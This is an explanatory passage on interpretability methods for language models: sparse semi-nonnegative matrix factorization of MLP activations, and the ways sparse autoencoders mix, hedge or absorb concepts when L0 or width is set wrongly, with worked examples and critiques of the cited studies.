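SNMF with 100 atoms can therefore reconstruct activations at least as well as the first 99 principal components, by copying them. If all the activations lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin, as nonzero activations do after a ReLU, an exact factorization doesn't need the extra atom. Separating concepts with SNMF requires another constraint.

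### A limit on the neurons in each atom

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva impose a sparsity constraint on the atoms by keeping the largest 1% of the entries in each atom, by absolute value, and setting the rest to zero. An MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so each atom can include about 143 of them.

The coefficients only have to be nonnegative. The method doesn't limit how many latents are active on one input, or how many inputs a latent fires on. Unlike an SAE, it therefore assumes that each concept uses few neurons.

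With the paper's Z and Y renamed D and Z, one round looks like this:

1. Find the best dictionary for the current code: **D ← AZᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹**. The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable.
2. In each atom, keep the largest 1% of entries and set the others to zero.
3. Scale each latent's coefficients to length 1 and its atom by the opposite factor, so that DZ stays the same.
4. Update the code: **Z ← Z ⊙ √( ([DᵀA]₊ + [DᵀD]₋Z) / ([DᵀA]₋ + [DᵀD]₊Z) )**

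Here [M]₊ contains the positive entries of M and [M]₋ contains the absolute values of its negative entries, with zeros elsewhere. The multiplication ⊙, the division and the square root are elementwise.

In the code update, the numerator minus the denominator is Dᵀ(A − DZ), the dot product of each atom with the part of each input that the reconstruction misses. A coefficient grows if its atom points towards the missing part and shrinks if it points away. Since the update multiplies each coefficient by a non-negative number, no coefficient can change sign.

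The starting code must be strictly positive because the updates are multiplicative, so a coefficient that reaches zero stays there. The paper's appendix draws the starting code uniformly between 0 and 1 and the atoms from a normal distribution; the main text mistakenly swaps the two distributions. The appendix also describes step 3 as scaling the columns of the code, but only scaling its rows leaves the product unchanged.

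Gillis and Kumar add that this update converges much more slowly than solving for one row of the code at a time, and isn't guaranteed to reach even a local optimum. Starting from k-means clusters instead of random numbers reduced the average number of rounds Shafran and colleagues needed from 3,325 to 1,484, with similar final scores.

Unneeded coefficients often shrink towards zero without reaching it, so L0 can be misleading for these codes. The effective number of active latents is a better measure of sparsity.

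### One round on a small matrix

Take a layer with three neurons and two inputs:

| | Legal text | Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | −2 |

Neuron 2 is polysemantic. Suppose the current code mixes the two concepts:

| | Legal text | Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Latent 2 | 1 | 3 |

Leave out λ and the scaling, and let each atom keep two of its three entries.

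The dictionary update gives the atoms (0.75, 0.5, 0.25) and (−0.25, 0.5, −0.75). They already reconstruct both inputs perfectly, so without a limit on the atoms, the code update would change nothing and SNMF would stop with two latents that each respond to both concepts.

Step 2 removes the smallest entry of each atom, which leaves (0.75, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, −0.75). None of the dot products in the code update is negative now, so only [DᵀA]₊ and [DᵀD]₊Z remain. For latent 1 the update gives:

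- Legal text: 3 × √(2.5/2.69) ≈ 2.89
- Monday: 1 × √(1/1.56) = 0.80

Latent 2 changes in the same way, with the concepts swapped. Latent 1's response to Monday has fallen from 33% to 28% of its response to legal text. After 100 rounds, the figure is about 2%, and the atoms approach multiples of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). The method has separated the concepts even though both atoms still include neuron 2.

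The limit works here because each correct atom leaves out one neuron. If a layer spreads its concepts across more neurons, the limit will cut off parts of the atoms. The atom that Bricken and colleagues found for Arabic script had 27 sizeable entries among 512 neurons, and a 1% limit would have kept about five of them. Shafran and colleagues used 5% for GPT-2 Small because its layers have fewer neurons.

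### Detecting concepts

For their main tests, Shafran and colleagues picked 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. They factored the activations on these 200 sentences into 100 to 400 atoms, for several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small.

GPT-4o-mini then described each latent from the tokens with the largest coefficients and wrote five new sentences that fit the description and five unrelated ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the atom and any token's activation vector. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of the average for fitting sentences to the average for unrelated ones, so a positive score means the atom matches its description.

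More than 75% of the SNMF latents had positive scores. The SNMF latents did about as well as or better than latents from large public SAEs, and they beat SAEs with 100 latents that the researchers trained on the same 200 sentences. Those small SAEs were a weak baseline, even after 252 training runs with different settings, because their codes were too dense with little regularisation and many latents died with more. The comparison with them is therefore better evidence of how SAEs perform with very little data than of how they perform in general.

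Using more atoms usually raised the scores, but in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B it lowered them, perhaps because the atoms then outnumbered the concepts to find.

### Steering the model's output

A direction can match a concept without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B the prompt "I think that" and added a multiple of each direction as the model continued the text. They tried seven strengths and both signs, with eight continuations each. GPT-4o-mini graded each continuation from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. Each latent's score is the harmonic mean of the two grades at its best setting.

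SNMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on unrelated sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. The average on the concept sentences also reflects anything else they happen to share, which may explain how SNMF could beat this method without using labels.

The size of SNMF's lead is uncertain. The SNMF atoms come from text about 20 recognisable concepts, while the public SAE latents are a random sample from very large dictionaries and probably include obscure ones that are harder to express or judge. For later layers, a latent is described using the tokens that its direction makes more or less likely, so the test partly checks whether adding the direction promotes tokens it was already known to promote. This applies to every method.

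The absolute scores are also low. In layer 23 of Llama, the best of the layers in the table below, the average was 0.45 out of 2. The table compares atoms that keep 1%, 5% and 10% of their entries in that model:

| | Layer | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| | 8 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| | 16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| | 23 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| | 31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
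| Detection | 0 | 2.99 | 2.60 | 2.51 |
| | 6 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.78 |
| | 12 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| | 18 | 2.35 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| | 25 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.98 |
| | 31 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The 1% setting scores highest for steering in all five layers. With 100 latents per setting, the gap between 1% and 10% in layer 23 is about two and a half standard errors, and most of the other gaps are within the noise. For detection, 10% scores highest in four of the six layers, so the table gives no reason to prefer 1% there, although the researchers call it the best setting on both tests.

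The SNMF evaluation doesn't include a comparison with atoms that keep all their entries. Given Gillis and Kumar's theorem, that would be the most informative baseline, because it would show how much of SNMF's success comes from sparsity.

A language model wrote the data, described the latents and graded the results. Shafran and colleagues compared 50 of the grades with human grades and found a rank correlation of 0.8, which supports the model's grading but not its data or descriptions. They also note that their benchmarks use fewer than 500 atoms and that using more will take more engineering.

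### Neurons that several concepts share

Each atom is a short list of neurons, so the neurons two atoms share are easy to count. If the 143 neurons in each Llama atom were chosen at random from the 14,336 neurons, two atoms would share between one and two on average.

Shafran and colleagues looked at the atoms for the seven days of the week, which they got from sentences about units of time. These atoms shared many more neurons with one another than with other atoms. Saturday and Sunday shared additional neurons, as did the weekdays. Each day also had neurons that no other day used.

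To find out what these groups do, they amplified them one at a time in GPT-2 Large, again with the prompt "I think that". They measured the change in the logits of the seven day names, which are the scores that the model turns into probabilities:

| Amplified neurons | Change for the day itself | Change for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
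| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

The neurons that all seven days share raised every day's logit by 4.7 to 6.0. Each day's exclusive neurons raised that day's logit and lowered those of the other days in 40 of 42 cases. The exceptions were Thursday's neurons, which also raised Wednesday's logit, and Saturday's, which also raised Sunday's. Tuesday's exclusive neurons barely raised Tuesday's logit and mainly lowered those of the other days.

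The model seems to build "Monday" from a general part that means something like "day of the week" and a specific part that selects the day. If so, a neuron involved in several concepts is a reused component, and its contribution depends on which other neurons are active with it. An analyst who studied one of the shared neurons alone would see it fire for all seven days, and switching it off would affect all seven.

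Unlike superposition, where the overlap between concepts is a tolerable drawback, this account says the overlap carries information that the concepts have in common. But it explains only some shared neurons. One that fires on every weekday arguably is monosemantic and represents "day of the week". The account doesn't fit the InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces and car fronts, because nobody has found anything that cats and cars share. The experiment also tracked only the names of days, so the shared neurons might represent something broader, such as dates or time in general.

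The researchers looked for such structure by factoring the dictionary itself into fewer atoms. In GPT-2 Small, atoms for single days merged into "weekend" and "middle of the week", and then into "day of week". To look beyond weekdays, they repeated this on 873 sentences about everyday objects and their parts, and amplified each general atom and the specific atoms below it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 tokens that a general atom promoted most included 46% of the top tokens of its specific atoms, compared with 5% for randomly paired atoms. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 37% and 0%. Some of this overlap follows from the method, because the general atoms have to reconstruct the specific ones and so tend to use the same neurons, which the comparison with random pairs doesn't control for.

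### Choosing between factorization and an SAE

In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) used 480 million tokens to train transcoders with 24,576 to 98,304 latents. Transcoders are SAE-like layers that imitate an MLP block. SNMF has so far worked at a much smaller scale, with a few hundred atoms and a few hundred sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that large-scale comparisons between the two approaches are still scarce.

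A few hundred atoms describe only the concepts in the chosen text, not everything a layer represents, so the analyst has to know roughly which concepts to look for and collect sentences that contain them. The analyst can use more text, but the whole matrix A has to fit in memory. At four bytes per number, the activations of one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B on a million tokens take up 57 GB. An SAE is trained in batches, so its data doesn't have to fit in memory all at once.

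Factorization has an advantage over SAEs when the data are few and fixed. Suslik and colleagues tried to erase concepts such as Harry Potter from a language model by editing its token embeddings, and a model has only one of these per token in its vocabulary. They moved the sparsity limit to the coefficients, so that each latent keeps only the 1% of tokens whose coefficients are largest in absolute value. They scored the results from 0 to 1, combining how well the model forgot the concept with how well it kept its other abilities. Factorization scored 0.72 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.79 on Llama-3.1-8B, while SAEs trained on the same embeddings scored 0.41 and 0.25. Part of the gap may be due to the different rule they had to use to select the SAE latents.

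Even then, the number of atoms must be chosen carefully. For Llama, doubling it from 200 to 400 lowered the score on eight concepts from 0.85 to 0.57. The results also depend on the random start. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) classes both semi-nonnegative factorization and ordinary SAEs as methods whose units change from one run to the next.

SNMF's clearest strength is that it links each atom to the neurons that make it up. Multiplying an atom by the MLP block's output weights gives the direction that these neurons jointly add to the residual stream. An SAE trained on the block's output doesn't provide a list of neurons for each feature. Other methods can be given a similar link, though. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) adds a training loss that pulls each transcoder latent towards a combination of a few neurons.

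Coding a new input takes more work than with an SAE, because the analyst has to keep the dictionary fixed and solve for the coefficients. Gillis and Kumar's row-by-row update does this for one activation vector a:

**zᵢ ← max(0, dᵢ·(a − Σₖ≠ᵢ zₖdₖ) / ‖dᵢ‖²)**

The new activation (1, 2, −1) is the sum of the atoms (1, 1, 0) for legal text and (0, 1, −1) for Monday, so its correct code is (1, 1). Both coefficients start at zero. The first becomes 1.5, then the second becomes 0.75, then the first 1.13 and the second 0.94, and so on towards (1, 1). No penalty shrinks the coefficients. As long as the atoms are linearly independent, which is likely when there are far fewer atoms than neurons, only one code fits best.

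A quicker option is to compute the cosine similarity between the activation and each atom, as Shafran and colleagues did in their detection test. However, this doesn't show which atom a shared neuron is firing for. The activation for a purely legal text has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the Monday atom because the legal and Monday atoms both include neuron 2, while solving for the code gives Monday a coefficient of zero.

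## Concepts that occur together: mixing under a wrong sparsity limit

If a sparsity limit is too strict, an SAE has to leave out some of the concepts in an input. It can then lower its error by putting two concepts that often occur together into one atom, which makes the latent polysemantic.

Take two concepts, legal text and Monday, with strength 1 and directions at right angles, and let at most one latent fire per input. Compare a dictionary of two pure atoms with one that has a legal-text atom and a joint atom, the sum of both directions. For now, the SAE has to use each atom whole, with a coefficient of 1. These are the squared errors:

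| Input contains | Share of inputs | Two pure atoms | Legal text and joint atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| Only legal text | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Only Monday | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The mixed dictionary has the lower average error. Its advantage grows if coefficients can vary, because half of the joint atom reconstructs a Monday text with an error of 0.5, which lowers the average to 0.1. Tilting the joint atom slightly towards Monday lowers the average further, to 0.084.

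A limit of one latent matches the average number of concepts per input, which is 0.2 + 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 1, but TopK applies that limit to every input. BatchTopK with the same k could use two latents where both concepts are present and none where both are absent, so the pure atoms would have no error.

### Experiments with known concepts

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied this kind of mixing on synthetic activations with known concepts and a known true L0 (the average number of concepts present per input). It began with five concepts at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each was present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One concept, the hub, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

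A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five concepts perfectly. Another SAE started from the correct dictionary but had an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. The latents for the four non-hub concepts each picked up some of the hub concept but nothing of one another. When the correlations were negative, they picked up a negative amount of the hub, and when there was no correlation, they stayed pure.

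The mixing got worse as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7. Below that, the latents hardly resembled the concepts.

Negative mixing is a particular problem because most pairs of concepts in language have little to do with each other. One example is a latent for French poetry that contains some "minus Harry Potter". Steering with such a latent could push a model's activations in a direction that never occurs in normal use.

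A larger experiment had 50 concepts, some much more common than others, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11:

| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes concepts, and those for common concepts are the worst |
| 11 | Every latent matches one concept |
| 18 | Many latents are correct, but others mix concepts |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would favor the trained SAE.

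This weakens comparisons of SAE designs, such as TopK, Gated and JumpReLU, by their reconstruction error at equal L0. If L0 is set below its true value, a design can have a lower error because it is better at mixing concepts.

JumpReLU SAEs gave similar results on the synthetic data. Their L0 settled close to 11 for a wide range of penalty weights, so they were less sensitive to the analyst's choice.

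### Why training leaves the correct dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error when the limit is too low. They tilt the atom for concept i towards concept j by a small amount ε and calculate how the error changes. Let mᵢ and mⱼ be the strengths of the two concepts.

- If latent i fires and concept j is present but left out, the squared error falls from mⱼ² to (mⱼ − εmᵢ)²/(1 + ε²). For small ε, this is a reduction of about 2εmᵢmⱼ.
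- If latent i fires and concept j is either absent or represented by its own latent, the error rises, but only in proportion to ε².
- If latent i doesn't fire, nothing changes.

For a small enough tilt, the gain always exceeds the loss. In the opening example, suppose the legal-text latent fires whenever both concepts are present. Tilting its atom from (1, 0) towards (1, 0.1) lowers the error on those inputs from 1 to 0.80 and raises it on purely legal texts from 0 to 0.01. The average error falls from 0.3 to 0.24.

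The theorem covers any number of concepts, as long as some inputs contain more of them than the limit allows. It assumes that the concepts' directions are at right angles, that their strengths vary continuously, and that the SAE uses TopK, has no biases and shares its weights between encoder and decoder. Under these conditions, gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there, so a better starting point or a different random seed can't solve the problem.

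### When L0 is too high

With too high an L0, the SAE can represent every concept present, so it has no reason to mix them. But it also has no reason to keep them apart. Suppose the SAE in the opening example may use two latents per input, and its atoms are (1, −½) and (−½, 1):

| Input contains | Activation | Code with mixed atoms | Code with pure atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only legal text | (1, 0) | (1.33, 0.67) | (1, 0) |
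| Only Monday | (0, 1) | (0.67, 1.33) | (0, 1) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, although each latent in the mixed one responds to both concepts. A limit of two latents doesn't rule out the mixed codes.

The LessWrong post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports this difference between low and high limits in a test with 20 concepts, one of which was correlated with all the others. The true L0 was about 5. With an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed the shared concept into all the other latents. With an L0 of 6, some latents were slightly wrong, with no systematic pattern. With an L0 of 8, most latents were completely wrong.

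A limit that is too high also affects different concepts than one that is too low. As one SAE's L0 fell from 10 to 2 during training, the latents for rare concepts were the worst while L0 was too high, and the latents for common concepts broke once it was too low.

Starting training with too high an L0 is therefore safer than starting with one that is too low. In the test with 50 concepts, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved L0 gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 training steps and kept it there for another 5,000. An SAE that started at 20 learned the correct concepts, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

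They suggest that training at a low L0 leads to a local minimum that the SAE can't easily leave. Their theorem doesn't prove this, because it concerns the correct dictionary under a low limit, not the mixed dictionary under the correct limit. The SAE also trained for only 5,000 steps at the correct L0, so we can't tell whether longer training would have repaired the latents.

### Too few latents

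An SAE can also mix concepts because it has too few latents to give each concept its own, even if the number of active latents isn't limited. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging and study it in an SAE with a single latent. The data contain two concepts at right angles. Concept A is present in 25% of inputs, and only its relation to concept B varies:

| Relation | B's frequency when A is present | B's frequency when A is absent | What the latent learned |
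|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | A only |
| B requires A | 20% | 0% | A plus about a quarter as much B |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | A plus some B, unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | A minus some B |

A simple calculation explains the signs. If the latent fires exactly when A is present, the best amount of B in its atom is B's frequency when A is present minus B's frequency when A is absent. For independent concepts this difference is zero, and the decoder bias, b_dec, supplies the average amount of B. In the experiment, the bias learned B with a strength of 0.2.

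When B requires A, the calculation gives a direction with 0.2 times as much B as A, slightly less than the quarter in the trained SAE. The trained SAE's direction contains more B because the encoder also picks up B. When the same direction is used for encoding and decoding, the best one contains 0.24 times as much B as A.

An L1 penalty helps only when A and B are positively correlated and B sometimes occurs without A. Mixing some B into the encoder then makes the latent fire on inputs that contain B alone, which increases the penalty. The penalty doesn't help if B requires A, because no input contains B alone. It also doesn't help if the correlation is negative, because the encoder then mixes in a negative amount of B, which never makes the latent fire more often.

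Adding a second latent solved the problem for both the positive and the negative correlation, even with a low penalty. But nobody knows how many latents would be enough in a language model.

Width also affects which L0 is best. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on their 50 concepts, the latents were purest near an L0 of 7.6. On average, an input contains 7.6 of the 25 most common concepts and 11 of all 50. Some mixing remained even at that L0, because the other 25 concepts had no latents.

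To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent's atom had included the direction of a concept that lacked its own latent, the atom should lose that direction once a new latent represents the concept. They measured how far the old atoms moved along the new ones, compared with an SAE trained on the same text without extra latents. They then subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

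For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the result was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than for wider ones. It was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. L0 had much less effect than width.

The trend across widths is better evidence than the value at any one width, because random directions are a weak control. New atoms tend to lie in directions where activations vary a lot, and old atoms may drift more in those directions anyway.

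A single example supports interpreting this as hedging. The researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent fired on CSS scripts in HTML. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such scripts.

### The cost of monosemanticity

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* treats mixing as one side of a three-way tradeoff. It borrows two terms from the theory of data compression: rate, R, is the average L0, and distortion, D, is the average squared error. It then adds a measure of polysemanticity, P, for which one has to know the true directions of the concepts. For each atom, take the squared cosine similarity with every concept and keep the largest. P is the average over m atoms of one minus this value:

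**P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − maxₗ cos²(dᵢ, vₗ))**

Here dᵢ is an atom and vₗ is the direction of a concept. If the concepts are at right angles, a pure atom contributes 0, an equal mixture of two concepts contributes ½, and an equal mixture of three contributes ⅔. The mixed dictionary in the opening example has one pure atom and one equal mixture, so its P is ¼.

P doesn't measure whether a dictionary covers all the concepts. If every atom were a copy of the same concept, P would still be zero. P can also fail to detect mixing when concepts overlap. In the earlier two-neuron layer, the atoms for legal text, Monday and Korean are 120 degrees apart. An atom that is the sum of legal text and Monday points exactly opposite to Korean. Its squared cosine similarity with Korean is 1, so it counts as perfectly monosemantic under P.

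The paper's most general theorem is that lowering the allowed P can never reduce the lowest achievable L0 at a given error, or the lowest achievable error at a given L0. This is because a stricter limit on P leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. The theorem needs no assumptions about the concepts, but it would also hold for any other measure in place of P. It also allows for monosemanticity without any increase in L0 or error, as in the opening example if both latents may fire.

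To calculate the cost, the paper assumes that concepts are at right angles and have strength 1, and that atoms are binary, meaning that each one contains a concept either fully or not at all. A pure SAE that fires only for concepts that are present then satisfies

**D + R = the average number of concepts per input**

Each concept the SAE represents adds one active latent and removes one unit of error. In the opening example, the pure dictionary has D = 0.3 and R = 0.7, which add up to 1. The mixed dictionary can leave Monday texts without an active latent at no extra error, which gives D = 0.2 and R = 0.5. A pure SAE would need an L0 of at least 0.8 to reduce the error to 0.2.

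The paper also works out when mixing pays for three concepts, A, B and C, and an SAE with two latents that may both fire. Suppose the best pure SAE represents B and C. Replacing the atom for B with a joint atom for A and B lowers the error exactly when

**P(A and B) > P(B without A)**

So mixing gives a lower error if A is present in more than half of the inputs that contain B. Say 12% of inputs contain both A and B, 8% contain B without A, and 4% contain A without B. The pure SAE misses A wherever it occurs, for an error of 0.16. The mixed SAE misses whichever of A and B occurs without the other, for an error of 0.12. C doesn't affect the comparison because both SAEs represent it perfectly.

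The results differ in what they assume:

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| A stricter limit on P never lowers the best L0 or error | Nothing about the concepts |
| D + R equals the average number of concepts | Right angles, strength 1, binary atoms, a pure SAE |
| Mixing pays if A accompanies B more than half of the time | Right angles, strength 1, binary atoms, no biases |

In a simulation with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the concepts can't all be at right angles, the best SAEs still had higher error or L0 when P had to be lower. This supports the direction of the tradeoff, but not the exact formulas.

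### Correlation or joint occurrence

The two accounts disagree about what causes mixing. Chanin and colleagues attribute it to correlation, where concepts occur together more or less often than by chance. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* attributes it to joint occurrence, which is how often both concepts are present, and considers correlation at best a proxy.

The three-concept inequality allows mixing even without correlation. Suppose A, B and C are independent and each is present in 60% of inputs. Then A is present in more than half of the inputs that contain B. The pure SAE has an error of 0.6, and the mixed SAE has an error of 0.48.

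But this example depends on the SAE having no biases. With a decoder bias of 0.6 in the direction of A, the pure SAE's error falls to 0.24, and no mixture of atoms can improve on that.

Under the inequality, concepts can also be strongly correlated without mixing. Let B be "day of the week", present in 10% of inputs, and A be "Monday", present in 4%, always with B. Their correlation is 0.61, but Monday appears in only 40% of the inputs that have a day of the week. The pure SAE's error is 0.04, compared with 0.06 for the joint atom.

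This case depends on atoms being binary. An atom with half as much "Monday" as "day of the week" has an error of only 0.02, so an ordinary SAE would mix the two concepts.

The same disagreement appears within *Sparse but Wrong*. Its theorem requires only that concepts occur together. Because strengths are positive, the theorem always predicts positive mixing, even for negatively correlated concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the direction reverses for negative correlations. This doesn't follow from their formula, but it did happen in their experiments, where uncorrelated concepts didn't mix.

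The decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out, can explain the difference. Training sets the bias so that the average amount of each concept missing from the reconstruction is zero. The pull on latent i's atom towards concept j is then proportional to the covariance between latent i's coefficient and the missing amount of concept j. Negative covariance gives negative mixing, and zero covariance gives none.

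Correlation therefore predicts mixing better than joint occurrence does in SAEs with a decoder bias, which most have, while the reverse holds in SAEs without one. TopK is a partial exception because it drops a latent when others are stronger on the same input. The missing amount of one concept then depends on which other concepts are present, even if they occur independently, so we should expect TopK SAEs to mix some uncorrelated concepts. BatchTopK avoids this when the batch is large, because it then acts almost like a fixed threshold. The synthetic experiments used only BatchTopK and JumpReLU, so they did not test this prediction for TopK.

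### Whether only a change of data can help

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* concludes from its toy model that reducing polysemanticity without raising L0 or error requires different training data, and that changing the architecture or optimizer is not enough. Its final conclusion is milder and calls for changes to all three.

The stronger claim is true by definition if an SAE already has the lowest possible error for its L0 and no other kind of SAE is allowed. But an analyst who wants monosemantic latents can accept a higher L0 or error. Several changes work on the same data:

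- *Raising L0.* In the synthetic experiments, setting L0 to its true value was enough to recover the concepts.
- *Adding latents.* A second latent removed the hedging between two correlated concepts.
- *Changing how the limit applies.* In the opening example, replacing TopK with BatchTopK at the same k makes pure atoms optimal, although the average number of active latents rises from 0.7 to 1.
- *Training with two limits at once.* *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* adds the reconstruction error at an L0 of 4 to 20 times the error at an L0 of 8. This recovered all 20 concepts, whose true L0 was about 5. With equal weights, some mixing remained, and the right weight would be harder to find without knowing the concepts.

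Another option is the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct each activation several times, for example from its first 128 latents, its first 512 and so on up to the full set. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts and counteracts absorption, where a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. But the small sets are themselves narrow SAEs, so they hedge, meaning that their latents mix concepts that occur together.

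Chanin and colleagues found that the two errors push a general latent's encoder in opposite directions, and that giving the smaller sets less weight in the loss can make the errors roughly cancel. In a toy model with one general and three equally common specific concepts, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. When the specific concepts differed in frequency, no single weight was right for all of them. On Gemma 2 2B, a Matryoshka SAE that weighted each set 0.75 times as much as the next larger one did better on several benchmarks than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE.

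Changing the data can also reduce the mixing, but may not remove it. Suppose we resample the inputs in the opening example so that 10% contain both concepts and each concept appears alone in 30%. With one latent per input and no biases, the best dictionary still has one pure and one mixed atom, but the mixed atom points 17 degrees away from the pure Monday direction, down from 36 degrees. Resampling also makes the SAE less representative of the text the model normally processes.

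When two concepts never occur apart, no unsupervised method based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). If every legal text mentioned a Monday, a single joint atom would reconstruct all of them perfectly, and nothing in the activations would show that it stood for two concepts. To separate the concepts, the analyst would need legal texts that don't mention a Monday, or labels from some other source.

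Setting L0 correctly doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the right concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a synthetic test of SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, the true value. When some concepts were much more common than others, every SAE design captured only the most common ones.

Correlation may also matter less in realistic data than in the small experiments. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 overlapping concepts, many arranged in hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. As they increased the random correlations between concepts, most SAEs reconstructed the activations better, but their latents became worse at detecting concepts. Mixing should produce this pattern, though the effect was small.

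Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents on this benchmark despite poor reconstruction, so architecture made a difference even on the same data. The researchers think that the hierarchy among concepts, an extreme form of correlation, and the overlap between concepts probably mask the effect of the weaker random correlations.

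## Nested concepts: absorption and splitting

Some concepts are nested, so that one never occurs without the other. Every text about Monday, for example, is also about a day of the week. An SAE can get such concepts wrong even if it has a latent for each of them, because a sparser code than the true one reconstructs the activations equally well.

Suppose "day of the week" occurs alone in 20% of inputs and together with "Monday" in another 10%. Both have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. Here are two possible codes, with the coefficient for "day of the week" first:

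| Input contains | Share of inputs | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "day of the week" | 20% | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "Day of the week" and "Monday" | 10% | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Neither | 70% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average L0 | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the last column, the Monday atom is the sum of both directions, so it can reconstruct a Monday text on its own. Both codes have zero reconstruction error, but the wrong one has fewer active atoms, so a sparsity penalty favours it.

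This is called absorption, and it leaves the general latent representing "day of the week, except Monday". The Monday latent still fires only on Mondays, so it looks monosemantic to anyone who checks its inputs, but its atom contains both "Monday" and "day of the week". Switching off the general latent would therefore leave "day of the week" in every text that mentions Monday.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) first demonstrated this effect and proved that increasing absorption lowers the L1 penalty at every stage. If the Monday atom contains a share δ of the general direction, the general latent's coefficient on Monday texts drops to 1 − δ, and the average L1 is 0.4 − 0.1δ. Gradient descent can therefore move from the correct dictionary to full absorption while the loss falls throughout.

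In the proof, the Monday atom can grow longer, which by itself lowers L1. But the result also holds if every atom has length 1. The Monday coefficient then rises to √2 under full absorption, and the average L1 still falls from 0.4 to 0.34.

### Absorption with known concepts

Chanin and colleagues first trained an SAE with four latents on four synthetic concepts at right angles. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When one concept occurred only together with a more common one, the common concept's latent stopped firing on inputs containing both. The SAE still learned the two concepts that remained independent perfectly.

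Absorption is often partial. A joint atom fixes the ratio between the two concepts' strengths, so it can't reconstruct them exactly if their strengths vary. When the researchers varied the strength of the general concept, its latent fired weakly to make up the difference. With the specific concept present, the general latent's coefficient was 0.22 when the general concept had a strength of 1, and zero when it had a strength of 0.75.

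Absorption doesn't require strict nesting either. In another test, the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent's coefficient was 1.00 when only its concept was present and 0.67 when both concepts were present.

A BatchTopK SAE also showed absorption, although it has no sparsity penalty. The test used 12 concepts with a true L0 of 2.14, but the SAE's L0 was limited to 2. Separate latents for the concepts would have exceeded that limit, while full absorption needs an L0 of only 1.9. The test therefore doesn't show that BatchTopK absorbs concepts when its L0 is high enough. With an L0 of at least 2.14, the correct dictionary would have had no error, so absorption could not have reduced it.

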